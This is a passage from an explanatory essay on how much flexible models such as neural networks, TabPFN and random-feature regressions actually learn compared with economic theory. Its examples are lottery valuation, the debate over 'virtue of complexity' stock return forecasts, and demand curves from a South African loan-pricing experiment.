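### How much of the predictable part a model captures

If errors are squared, the best prediction for each lottery is the average answer. A simple table of those averages, one for each of the 25 lotteries about gains, therefore estimates the lowest error that any method could achieve with these inputs. Economists compare a model with this lower limit and with a crude baseline, using a measure they call completeness:

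completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best error)

*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) used the lottery's average payout as the baseline prediction. The baseline's mean squared error on held-out answers was 98.32, compared with 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the table of averages. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87), or 0.95.

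The remaining error is large because people value the same lottery very differently. A squared error of 61.87 means that predictions typically miss by nearly 8 francs. A network given only the prizes and probabilities can't get below this either. At best it would cut the typical error from 7.98 francs to 7.87, so extra flexibility could barely improve predictions on these questions.

Completeness depends on the baseline. For the same experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues give expected utility a completeness of 0.18 and Einsiedler gives it 0.62, mainly because Einsiedler starts from a worse baseline, the midpoint between the two prizes.

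### Fitting behaviour that nobody showed

Prospect theory might score 0.95 because it describes people correctly, or because it could have fitted almost anything. To tell these apart, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted it to invented data. They drew random certainty equivalents for the 25 lotteries, requiring each value to lie between the lottery's two prizes and a plainly better lottery to get at least as high a value as a worse one. They then chose the parameters that best fitted these values, and divided the theory's remaining error by the baseline's error on the same values. The theory's restrictiveness is the average of this ratio over 100 invented datasets. A model that can fit any such behaviour scores 0, and one that never improves on the baseline scores 1.

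Prospect theory scored 0.29, or 0.28 in the later version that Liang cites, so it removes about 70% of the baseline's error even when the behaviour is random. It removes 95% for real people, so it does capture something about them, but a good part of its success comes from flexibility. Although its formulas look quite specific and each parameter has a psychological meaning, together they exclude little beyond what the two conditions already exclude, so the theory assumes less than its equations suggest.

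The same exercise on simpler versions of the theory shows why counting parameters is a poor substitute.

| Version | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prospect theory | 3 (α, γ, δ) | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Without δ | 2 (α, γ) | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Without the utility curve | 2 (γ, δ) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 1 (α) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The two middle versions have the same number of parameters, but the one without the utility curve predicts better and rules out more. Adding the curve to that version raises completeness by only 0.04 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, which looks like a bad trade. Einsiedler compares two rules with no parameters, using a different scale for restrictiveness. Always predicting the midpoint scores 0.25 and always predicting the average payout scores 0.48, because the midpoint is closer to most conceivable behaviour.

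An older measure, which Selten proposed in 1991, is the fraction of possible datasets a model can fit exactly. It works for theories that only require, say, that people prefer more money to less. But a formula with three parameters can exactly fit only a vanishingly small fraction of possible lists of 25 values, so by this measure every such formula is as restrictive as possible. Restrictiveness avoids this problem by taking into account how close a model comes to the data when it can't fit them exactly.

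The measure itself depends on an assumption about what random behaviour looks like. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution of invented answers, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. When they dropped the condition about better lotteries, the score rose to 0.35. On lotteries with three prizes it was 0.50, so the theory rules out more when the questions are more complicated. The score of 0.28 is best read as a rough measure of how much prospect theory rules out on two-prize lotteries.

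It also leaves out what economists believe about the parameters. No one who knows the literature would expect γ to be 0.05, though the theory allows it. Einsiedler included such beliefs by drawing parameters from a distribution based on published estimates. On Einsiedler's scale, the formulas alone give prospect theory a restrictiveness of 0.14, while the formulas and the usual parameter values together give 0.96, though the second figure depends partly on how one combines the two. These beliefs also improve prediction. With parameters drawn from that distribution and not fitted to the Zurich answers, the theory's completeness was 0.64, compared with 0.97 after fitting. With parameters drawn evenly from the permitted range, it was −0.50, which is worse than guessing the midpoint every time.

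Many of the assumptions prospect theory makes in practice are therefore soft and come from experience with earlier participants. A network with random starting weights has no comparable source of information, though a pretrained one does.

### Networks on the same scale

In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) extended the measure to methods whose possible rules nobody can list. They simulated 100 rules for valuing lotteries, gave each method some examples of each rule's output, and tested it on new lotteries. One method was TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables of data. It takes a new table as input and makes predictions without changing its weights. Two others had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a prediction program, either in one go or with the chance to run code on the examples first.

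| Method | Restrictiveness with 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory without δ | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.582 |
| Full prospect theory | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| TabPFN | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Language model, one go | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Language model, running code | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.016 |

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the simulated behaviour is different. In this table, TabPFN rules out less than either version of prospect theory, as people who say that networks need fewer assumptions would expect. But TabPFN and the full theory differ by about 0.11, while the two versions of the theory differ by 0.46. Fixing δ at 1 therefore changes the score more than replacing the full theory with TabPFN does. On the real Zurich answers, the simpler version predicted almost as well as the full theory and the network, a better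 result than its 0.84 in the 2020 paper.

The columns also show the difference between hard and soft assumptions. Going from 50 to 200 examples reduces TabPFN's score by a third but barely changes prospect theory's scores. The simulated examples contained no noise, though, and real answers contain a lot, so a network would need far more real answers to learn the same rule.

The language model's two versions had almost identical completeness on the Zurich answers, 0.988 and 0.989, but very different restrictiveness. With 100 simulated examples, the version that couldn't run code chose a formula of prospect theory's general type 92% of the time, compared with 10% for the version that could. On the real answers, both chose such a formula in all ten rounds of testing. Neither was told to use economic theory, but the model's training data may well have included the theory, and perhaps the Zurich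 data, which are public.

When Fudenberg and colleagues told the first version that it was a data scientist, its restrictiveness fell by 0.145, but its accuracy on the Zurich answers barely changed. So a job title in a prompt is an unstated assumption, much like the starting weights in Breiman's experiment.

The same paper shows that relaxing a logit's assumptions can make its predictions about substitution worse. In simulated markets with 24 breakfast cereals, the ordinary logit had a restrictiveness of 0.183 for market shares, and a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between consumers, had 0.140. Both models were fitted only to the shares. For the effect of one cereal's price on another's sales, the ordinary logit scored 0.267 and the mixed logit 0.416, so the mixed logit was further from the true effects. TabPFN did better than both on this measure, at 0.172.

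### Predicting people in another experiment

All these tests use new answers or lotteries from the same source as the training data. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) instead examined out-of-domain prediction, in which a model fitted to one population or setting predicts another. They gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. They fitted each method to one group, used it unchanged to predict another, and repeated this for all 1,892 ordered pairs.

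The flexible methods were random forests, which average many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar training cases. Neither is a neural network. When training and test answers came from the same pool, each beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 pools. The differences were small, with prospect theory's error about 6% higher than the random forest's on average.

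Some pools are harder to predict than others, so the researchers also normalised the errors. They divided a method's error in the new pool by the lowest error any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to that pool. A normalised transfer error of 1 means that a method fitted to another pool predicted the new pool as accurately as the best method fitted directly to it, and 2 means that its error was twice as large.

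The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. These ranges are 81% forecast intervals, so the ratio for a new pool should fall inside them at least 81% of the time, provided the new pool arises in the same way as the other 44. The guarantee is below 90% because the new pool wasn't used to set the limits. The identical lower limits suggest that the forest often transferred well. But its bad cases were much worse than prospect theory's, and it was rarely much more accurate.

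Andrews and colleagues tested whether the forest had learned quirks of one group of people, using the 30 pools from a single study that ran the experiment in 30 countries. Participants in all but one of these pools faced the same 27 lotteries, and those in the last faced 23 of them. The intervals for the raw errors were indistinguishable across methods, and the normalised ones were much closer than before. Differences between people worsened the predictions of the theories and the flexible methods about equally. The forest's disadvantage appeared mainly when the new pool had faced different lotteries.

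In an example from the paper, the training data contain only one lottery, an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people value at 3. Expected utility can match this with a suitable utility curve, and so can a decision tree that always predicts 3. The researcher then asks about a second lottery, which pays 20 with a 10% chance and 10 otherwise, and people value it at 11. Expected utility with the same curve predicts just under 11. The tree still predicts 3, although the lottery can't pay less than 10. Expected utility does better here because it makes a strict assumption, that the same utility curve applies to every lottery, and this assumption is roughly true.

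The real data fit this account. In three of the pools, only the probabilities varied and the prizes stayed fixed. When one of these pools supplied the training data, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times in all other cases. The gap also narrowed when the researchers trained on three pools instead of one. The flexible methods transferred worse when the researchers tuned them by cross-validation within the training pool than when they kept the default settings.

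It is hard to say how a neural network would have done. Beyond the range of the training data, a forest's predictions become constant and those of this kind of kernel regression shrink towards zero. A network's predictions there would depend on its units, as in the umbrella shop. The later test with TabPFN doesn't settle the question, because the training and test lotteries came from the same range and no method had to move between subject pools. The study is therefore good evidence that economic structure helps with unfamiliar questions, but only indirect evidence about networks. A company faces the same difficulty when it uses past sales to predict demand at prices it has never charged.

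### Letting a network learn part of the theory

A researcher can also keep the structure and drop the formulas. Liang describes a study by Peterson and colleagues (2021) on choices between pairs of lotteries. In both theories, the value of a lottery is a sum over its prizes:

value = u(z₁)·π(p₁) + u(z₂)·π(p₂) + …

Here u gives the utility of a prize and π gives the weight placed on its probability. Economists usually choose a formula for each, such as z^α. Peterson and colleagues instead had a neural network learn these functions from the data. Their "neural expected utility" model learned only u and set π equal to the probability itself, while their "neural prospect theory" model learned both.

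This makes it possible to test the theory's central idea separately from its formulas. If neural prospect theory predicts better than neural expected utility, the gain comes from allowing for people distorting probabilities, without specifying in advance how they do it. The gain was slight. Neural prospect theory also predicted better than prospect theory with the usual weighting formulas, so those formulas excluded some real behaviour.

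The remaining assumption is strong, because the weight on a 10% chance must be the same whether the prize is 5 francs or 5,000, and whatever else the lottery might pay. A network without this constraint could learn a weight that depends on the payoffs. Liang lists this study among those in which existing economic models predicted far less accurately than machine learning, unlike in the Zurich results. That suggests the usual theories can be nearly complete for one kind of question about risk and miss a lot in another. If a network is free to learn u and π and the model still predicts poorly, the equation that combines them is more likely to be at fault.

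Theory can also enter through the inputs. Plonsky and colleagues (2017), again in Liang's account, trained algorithms to predict choices between two lotteries, starting with just the prizes and probabilities. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference between the two average payouts, reduced the mean squared error by over 70%. Adding 13 more inputs from psychological research, including measures of regret and whether only losses were possible, cut the remaining error by 37%, leaving less than a fifth of the original.

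The algorithm could in principle have calculated all of the added inputs from the prizes and probabilities, so they contained no new facts. Including them added an assumption about which calculations were likely to be useful. This assumption is soft, because the algorithm could ignore any input that didn't help. But "the network learned it from data" can misdescribe a model whose inputs already reflect decades of research on how people choose.

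Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) used a hard assumption instead. Their network predicts what people do in simple two-player games, where each player picks an action from a table of payoffs. They designed it so that reordering the actions only reorders its predictions. They also included layers that imitate a player working out what the opponent will do. Liang reports that it outperformed deep networks that used hand-designed inputs. An ordinary network would have to learn from examples that the order of the actions doesn't matter, but that assumption is built into this one. As a result, if people tend to pick whichever action comes first on the screen, the network can't learn that they do.

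## Stock market forecasts: an assumption found inside a flexible model

Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown knew what their network assumed about the order of actions because they had designed it that way, but financial economists have spent several years arguing about an assumption that nobody chose to build into a forecasting model. Three researchers forecast the US stock market with as many as 12,000 parameters and as few as 12 monthly observations, and reported that an investor could have profited from the forecasts. Critics replied that in such short windows the method mostly just predicts that recent returns will continue, whether or not returns really behave that way. By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged the findings, according to the newspaper column *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025).

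### Twelve months and 12,000 features

The original study is Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2024. Its target is next month's return on a broad index of US shares, minus the return on safe government debt. The method works like this:

1. Start with 15 predictors. Fourteen come from a standard dataset that Goyal and Welch compiled, and include inflation, the Treasury bill rate and the ratio of dividends to share prices. The other is the market's latest monthly return.
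2. Draw 15 random numbers, use them to weight the predictors, add up the result, and take the sine and cosine of the total. These two new variables are called random Fourier features. Repeat with fresh random numbers until there are up to 12,000 of them.
3. Using only the last 12 months, regress each month's return on the features from the month before. The regression is either ridge or "ridgeless", meaning ridge with a penalty so small that it only serves to pick the smallest coefficients that fit perfectly.
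4. Put today's features into the fitted equation to get a forecast, and invest in proportion to it. A forecast twice as high means holding twice as much stock, and a negative forecast means betting against the market.
5. Move forward a month and start again from step 3.

In his project slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) calls this model a two-layer neural network with fixed weights in the first layer. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the network is a linear regression on its hidden units and has an exact solution, which let critics work out what it does. An ordinary network also adjusts its hidden weights, so the results below don't automatically apply to one, though Kelly and colleagues cite work showing that very wide networks behave much like large linear models.

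The 12-month window is surprisingly short. Most of the predictors change slowly and stock returns are extremely noisy, so economists normally want decades of data. Kelly says the window was chosen because it reaches 1,000 parameters per observation without much computing and shows that large models can work in "shockingly small samples".

### The argument for more parameters

Econometrics students traditionally learn to keep models small. Kelly quotes Box and Jenkins's time series textbook, which recommends "the smallest possible number of parameters" that represents the data adequately. Kelly and colleagues argue that this advice suits someone who knows the right equation, and nobody knows the equation for stock returns. Instead of guessing it, the analyst can rely on universal approximation and use a great many features. A large model can approximate the true equation better than a small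 one, but its coefficients may be less stable.

They prove that, under their assumptions, the large model performs better. Once it has more features than observations, its expected forecast accuracy and investment performance both keep improving as it grows. The proof covers models that omit part of the truth, which is the realistic case. Extra features help by capturing more of that truth, so the theorem doesn't favour adding features unrelated to returns, as 양 (2025) points out in *Virtue of Complexity*, a review of the debate.

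The proof itself assumes that the numbers of features and observations both grow without limit, whereas the application has 12 observations. The theory also fixes total predictability and assumes that it is spread evenly, on average, over thousands of features. An econometrician who writes a three-variable regression assumes instead that nearly all the predictability is in those three variables. Nobody can easily check either assumption against 12 monthly returns.

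The theory predicts a pattern called double descent. As the number of features approaches the number of observations, the regression becomes just flexible enough to fit every past return exactly, but often only with huge, unstable coefficients, so its errors on new data become enormous. Beyond that point, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the ridgeless regression uses the set with the smallest coefficients overall. Adding features allows perfect fits with smaller coefficients, so the errors fall again.

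However, the second descent appears even when none of the features helps predict returns, as Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, so it doesn't show that the model has found anything. In that case, with many uncorrelated features, the error from overfitting is the variance of the noise divided by (c − 1), where c is the number of features per observation. The error is four times the noise variance when c is 1.25, equal to it when c is 2, and a thousandth of it when c is 1,001. The largest model does best here only because its forecasts are almost constant.

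### What the strategy earned

Investors commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Kelly and colleagues report that, on data from 1926 to 2020, their strategy improved on buying and holding the market by up to about 0.47 a year on this scale. The t-statistics were near 3, and economists usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be luck. On its own, the strategy was no better than the market. Kelly gives its Sharpe ratio as 0.4, and Guo and colleagues calculate 0.51 for holding shares from 1931 to 2020. But the strategy made money at different times from the market, so an investor could gain by combining the two.

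Most of the models had a negative out-of-sample R², meaning that their squared errors were larger than those of a simple constant forecast. Investors can still make money from such forecasts. Suppose the best possible forecasts for two months are +1% and −1%, and a model predicts +10% and −10%. Its squared errors are large, but an investor who follows it bets in the right direction both times.

Kelly and colleagues also found that the strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions, and they describe this as something the model learned. Kelly and coauthors later found similar patterns in foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

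### The forecast as an average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the ridgeless version does. With more features than months, the regression fits all 12 past returns exactly, and its forecast takes the form

forecast = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w₁₂·r₁₂

where r₁ is the latest monthly return and r₁₂ the oldest in the window. Each weight depends on how closely today's features resemble the features that preceded that return.

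With thousands of random features, this resemblance has a simple formula. The sine and cosine from one random draw combine through the identity cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b = cos(a − b), and averaging over many draws gives

similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance)

The distance is between the two months' values of the 15 original predictors. The similarity is 1 when those values are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This formula, a Gaussian kernel, has no parameters to estimate and can replace all 12,000 features.

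To see the effect, suppose the window contains only two months, and ignore for now that the original study also rescales the features. Let k₁ be the similarity between the present and the latest past month, k₂ the similarity between the present and the earlier one, and s the similarity between the two past months. The weights then solve

w₁ + s·w₂ = k₁

s·w₁ + w₂ = k₂

Since the predictors drift slowly, let the squared distance be 0.5 between neighbouring months and 1 across two months. Then k₁ and s both equal exp(−1), or 0.37, and k₂ equals exp(−2), or 0.14. The solution is a weight of 0.37 on the latest return and 0 on the earlier one, because the earlier month is only as similar to the present as its similarity to the latest month implies. The forecast is therefore a rise of 0.74% after a 2% rise in the market, and a fall of 0.74% after a 2% fall.

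Now suppose the predictors become more volatile and all the squared distances double. The weight on the latest return drops to exp(−2), or 0.14, and the other weight stays at 0. After the same 2% rise, the forecast is only 0.27%, so the investor holds just over a third as much stock.

Momentum is an old strategy of buying after rises and selling after falls, and volatility timing means investing less when the market is turbulent. The method does both, but no step in it tests whether past rises tended to lead to further rises.

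That isn't a flaw in itself. The forecast of an ordinary linear regression is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs, and regressions can clearly learn from data. Suppose the earlier of the two months in the example had been very like the present, at a squared distance of 0.1, while the latest month was at a squared distance of 1 from both. The weights would then be 0.02 on the latest return and 0.82 on the earlier one. With decades of data, the method would similarly find the months whose economic conditions most resembled today's and average the returns that followed, which is a sensible way to forecast. The trouble comes from combining slow-moving predictors with a short window, because when there are only 12 months of data, the month most like this one is nearly always the latest one.

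In the full application, the researchers also divide each feature by its standard deviation within the window. Nagel has no exact formula for the effect, but found that adding the same amount to every month's similarity approximates it well. Doing so also moves some of the weight to older returns. The approximation's weights on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the 12,000-feature regression, and the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.93.

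Nagel then built a strategy that requires no fitting. It weights the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the average variance of the predictors over the same year. The table below compares strategies by information ratio, which is the average return not explained by holding the market, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return. On the real data, the simple strategy scored 0.388 and the 12,000-feature regression 0.255. When he controlled for the simple strategy as well as the market, the regression's unexplained return fell by about two thirds, and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9.

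The regression starts with the soft assumption that months with similar predictors have similar returns, which few economists would dispute. But in a 12-month window, this becomes the much more specific assumption that recent returns will continue, and 12 noisy observations can do almost nothing to override it. A list of the method's components would include sines, cosines and a regression, but not momentum.

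### Two tests with altered data

If the regression had learned from past returns that momentum pays, it should stop following momentum when momentum loses money. Nagel tested this by adding artificial noise to the real market returns so that worse months tended to follow good ones. He changed none of the predictors except the lagged market return, which he took from the altered series.

For a second test, he kept the real returns and scrambled the predictors. He fitted a simple equation to each predictor to separate its monthly surprises from its predictable movement, then flipped the sign of each surprise at random and rebuilt the series. The new predictors were as persistent as the originals and volatile at the same times, but they had lost much of any power they had to predict future returns.

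| Information ratio (t-statistic) | Real data | Returns altered to reverse | Predictors scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with 12,000 features | 0.255 (2.4) | −0.193 (−1.8) | 0.228 (2.2) |
| Volatility-timed momentum | 0.388 (3.7) | −0.432 (−4.1) | 0.388 (3.7) |

When returns reversed, the regression still followed momentum and lost money. The artificial noise had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a month, about twice the market's own, so no method could have learned much about reversals from 12 observations. A method that learns nothing should still break even on average, but this one's forecasts consistently pointed the wrong way. The loss is slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the formula for the weights is stronger evidence than the loss.

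Scrambling the predictors barely changed the results. Nagel acknowledges that this test is imperfect, because the scrambled predictors still show when the economy was turbulent, and turbulence might help to predict returns.

Nagel also calculated the best performance such a model could achieve. If the true rule involves 12,000 equally important features, then 12 months of data can reveal only 12 of its 12,000 dimensions, or a thousandth. With the noise level from Kelly and colleagues' numerical example, the best annual Sharpe ratio he could derive was 0.017. With no noise, so that the features predicted returns perfectly, it was only about 0.10. The original study had found around 0.30 for its largest models. Nagel reports that Fallahgoul, another critic, reached a similar conclusion using learning theory.

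Longer windows should help a method that learns from data, but in Nagel's calculations the information ratio fell to 0.161 with 60 months and 0.155 with 120. In related work on individual stocks, Kelly and coauthors got better results from 360 months than from 12, which is evidence against explaining the fall by saying that markets change and old data mislead. Nagel accepts that a model with 360 months of data is probably finding real patterns.

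### The reply from Kelly and Malamud

Two of the original researchers, Kelly and Malamud, respond at length in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025). They say that the criticisms "have little bearing" on their theory or findings but help to explain how complex models behave. Much of their reply depends on three ideas.

The first is the difference between nominal and effective complexity. Nominal complexity is the number of parameters, while effective complexity measures how much freedom the fitted model really has. The usual measure is its effective degrees of freedom, which reflects how strongly the fitted values respond when the observed outcomes change. For a ridge regression with an intercept, it equals

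1 + the sum over all directions of v / (v + z)

Each direction is an independent combination of the features, v is its variance in the data, and z is the penalty. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if its variance is far above the penalty, half a parameter if the two are equal, and almost nothing if its variance is far below. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion has about one effective degree of freedom, compared with 16 for an unpenalised regression on 15 predictors. By this measure, a 12,000-feature model fitted to 12 months of data can never have more than 12 effective degrees of freedom.

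This partly answers the objection that the model is far too large for its data. It also makes "complexity" a less apt word for the original title, since a model with 12 effective degrees of freedom isn't very complex, and performance may improve with the nominal number of parameters because the model is becoming simpler.

The second idea is implicit regularisation, in this case the minimum-norm preference for small coefficients. Kelly uses it to explain why his largest models don't produce wild forecasts. The kernel formula shows the same effect, because all 12 weights, and therefore the forecast, approach zero when today's predictors are far from everything in the window. This shrinkage also produces the volatility timing. Both sides describe the same behaviour but disagree about whether to call it learning.

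The third is limits to learning, the gap between what a model can learn from a finite sample and what someone who knew the true rule could predict. Kelly and Malamud agree with Nagel that small samples leave most of a complex rule undiscovered, but they draw a very different conclusion, which has since become a separate paper.

Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that errors in measuring the predictors can make larger models do worse. Kelly and Malamud reply that this is a special case of their theory, that enough added noise will ruin any model, and that larger models do better on the real data.

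Against Nagel, they make three points:

- They ran a placebo test with fake predictors that were as persistent and as correlated with one another as the real ones but had no connection to returns. The model's predictive power disappeared.
- In the test with reversing returns, Nagel changed what the model had to predict without changing the predictors to match, so it is no surprise that the model failed.
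- His simple strategy is a distillation of their model. He found it by studying what the model did, and it is easy to write down a simple rule once a complex one has shown the way.

Nagel answered the first point by noting that the fake predictors were equally volatile in every month, so the placebo removed the volatility timing along with everything else. His own scrambled predictors kept the changes in volatility, and the profits remained. On the second point, he noted that the latest market return was one of the 15 predictors, so the model had the information it needed to detect reversals. It would also be odd for the model to detect momentum so well from these predictors and reversals not at all.

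The distillation argument is the most interesting of the three. Complicated models do sometimes help researchers find a simple rule, but this one would have followed its rule in any market with slow-moving predictors, including one where the rule loses money. Nagel therefore seems to have found an assumption in the model rather than a pattern it learned from the market.

### The missing intercept

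A regression normally includes an intercept, a constant that lets the forecast differ from zero even when the predictors carry no information. The original study left it out. In 2023 Berk objected to this and to how the study averaged its results. The researchers had repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random weights, calculated the Sharpe ratio for each, and averaged the ratios. That average doesn't correspond to a return that any one investor could have earned. In 2025 Buncic showed that larger models no longer did better than small ones when the regression included an intercept and the forecasts were averaged before measuring performance.

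According to 양, Kelly and Malamud reply that they deliberately omitted the intercept so that the model wouldn't simply pick up the well-known momentum effect. They add that averaging many small models' forecasts creates an ensemble, which is really a complex model, and that small models do worse on other measures, such as the information ratio. They also argue that omitting the intercept hardly matters because the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero.

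Guo and colleagues dispute both justifications. The regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility rather than raw returns, and these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Leaving out the intercept therefore means ignoring a large and well-established average.

It also fails to exclude momentum. Slow-moving predictors hardly change over 12 months, which leaves many of the features nearly constant. A coefficient multiplied by a nearly constant feature acts as an intercept, and in the regression it captures the average return over the window. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average within the window, so that the features could no longer act as a constant. The table shows their results for ridgeless models from 1931 to 2020.

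| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic, allowing for the market | t-statistic, allowing also for the 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 12 returns | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features with an intercept | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, no intercept (original design) | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| 12,000 features, no intercept, averages removed | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

With an intercept, the large model's profits closely track those from using the average of the last 12 returns as the forecast. The correlation is 0.86, and the profits this strategy doesn't explain are not significant. When the researchers used cross-validation to set the penalty each month, it selected the largest available value, a billion, 48% of the time, which makes the forecast almost exactly equal to that average. The median model had 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. The researchers also replaced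 the features with blocks from other, randomly chosen periods. These worked just as well, and the real features ranked only at the 33rd percentile of Sharpe ratios.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the historical average also explains the original results, but the evidence is weaker than for the version with an intercept. The original design's profits have a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the average, and the t-statistic of 1.88 is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The volatility timing that Nagel identified probably accounts for some of the difference, since a plain average has none. But a 12-month average is itself a form of momentum, so Nagel's explanation and this one both imply that most of the profit came from extrapolating the previous year's returns.

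Nagel found that almost all of the gains from these strategies came before the 1970s. Guo and colleagues calculated that from 1975 to 2020, no version earned a significant return beyond the market's, and neither did the 12-month average.

### How predictable is the market in principle?

The paper that developed the idea of limits to learning is Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. It argues that poor forecasts can be consistent with a highly predictable market. A model with many parameters overfits noise, and for a large class of methods one can calculate how much damage this should do from the predictors alone. They call the result the limits-to-learning gap, L. If returns were pure noise, the model's out-of-sample R² would be about −L. If it does better than that, something must be predictable. Their lower bound on the true R² is

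(measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

Suppose a model's R² is −0.04 and L is 0.3. A model fitted to pure noise would have had an R² of −0.3, which is 0.26 lower, so the bound is 0.26 / 1.3, or 0.20. For US market returns, Chen and colleagues report a bound of at least 20%, although every measured R² was negative. The best machine-learning forecasts of monthly returns have an R² of 1% to 2%.

A true R² of 20% would be astonishingly high and would support the view that simple models miss most of what is predictable. The researchers could partly check the method on unexpected changes in the Treasury bill rate, where the bound was 10% and their best nonlinear model reached an R² of 10%. Nobody has come close to reaching the bound for market returns.

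The bound assumes that the unpredictable part of returns has the same variance every month, regardless of the predictors, but stock markets have long calm and turbulent periods. If a model puts its largest weights on past returns from calm months, as Nagel showed the random-feature regression does, overfitting does less damage than the formula implies. The model will then beat the benchmark for pure noise even if nothing is predictable, and the difference will appear in the bound as hidden predictability. It is unclear whether this accounts for much of the 20%.

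### Points still in dispute

Kelly and Malamud last revised their reply in November 2025, before Guo and colleagues' paper appeared. The critics have a much stronger case on the narrow question of 12-month windows, because the formula for the weights isn't open to interpretation and a separate team using different tests also traced the profits to recent average returns.

It is less clear whether volatility in the predictors contains useful information about returns. Both placebo tests indicate that the profits depend on this volatility. Kelly and Malamud can reasonably say that it is information in the data and that their model uses it. Nagel objects that the model would cut back in turbulent times even if those were the best times to buy. Settling this would require a long sample in which turbulence and returns had the opposite relationship, and such a sample may not exist.

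The general theorem also still holds. Nagel says he doesn't dispute that a large, properly regularised model often beats a small one chosen arbitrarily. Guo and colleagues don't rule out that machine learning with a better-suited design could forecast the market.

*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) compares random-feature ridge regression with always predicting zero. It derives a minimum penalty below which the regression can't beat the zero forecast, however strong the signal. Above that minimum, the regression does better if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. The signal must be stronger if the relationship between predictors and returns drifts over time. If the signal weakens after training, the damage grows with the number of features, which runs against the advice to use the largest model possible. With a penalty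 chosen according to this theory, Laguerre's portfolios did substantially better than a standard strategy of betting on short-term reversals. But to choose the penalty, the investor has to judge how much the signal might weaken, and can't learn this from the training data.

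## A field experiment on loan prices: putting a demand model inside a network

Laguerre's investor has to judge how a signal might weaken after training. A lender that sets interest rates similarly has to estimate how many customers would accept rates it has never offered. To address this problem, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, put an econometric demand model inside a neural network. The demand model fixes the form of the response to price, and the network learns how that response differs between customers.

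Their data come from an experiment that Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues described in 2010 in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* In 2003, a large South African lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients and drew each client's interest rate at random, from a range that depended on the client's credit risk. Rates went from 3.25% to 11.75% a month. The lender also varied the advertising at random, for example by including a photo of a smiling person in some letters. The clients were working people with little access to banks. The median loan was 1,000 rand, then about $150, and most loans ran for four months. Farrell and colleagues use only the 40,507 clients the lender classed as high risk, of whom 2,371 applied for a loan.

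### Three demand curves from the same letters

In their first exercise, Farrell and colleagues used only whether each client applied and the rate in the client's letter, which took 46 different values. They fitted random forests and neural networks to these data as a pure prediction problem, and then fitted a logit like the umbrella shop's.

A forest with standard settings gave a jagged curve, which limiting the depth of its trees smoothed. One neural network had hidden layers of 20, 50 and 20 units, and a smaller one had two layers of 10. Within the range of tested rates, the smoothed forest and both networks gave curves that looked like plausible demand curves, and the smaller network's curve was close to the logit's.

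Farrell and colleagues say that even rejecting the forest's jagged curve requires economic theory, because the usual prediction criteria don't require demand to be smooth or to fall as the price rises. That may be a little too strong, since a curve that follows noise usually also predicts held-out clients badly. With about 880 clients per interest rate on average, the sampling error in each observed application rate is typically around 0.8 percentage points, while demand falls by only about 2 points from the lowest interest rate to the highest. So even inside the tested range, the data can't determine the curve's shape very precisely.

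Farrell and colleagues then extended the curves, first to a rate of 20% a month and then to 200%. The forest's curve became flat, as a forest's predictions do beyond the range of its training data. If the same share of clients applied at any rate, revenue would rise without limit and the best rate would be infinite. The smaller network's curve moved away from the logit's, and so did its implied revenue. The logit's revenue peaked and then fell, which gave the lender a usable price.

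Sending more letters at the same 46 rates would not have fixed the forest's recommendation. The recommended rate would be infinite in every sample, so, as Farrell and colleagues point out, it has no statistical uncertainty. The textbook rule that demand never rises with price wouldn't fix it either, because a flat demand curve satisfies that rule. A finite best rate requires the stronger assumption that demand eventually falls faster, in percentage terms, than the rate rises.

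### Rates outside the experiment

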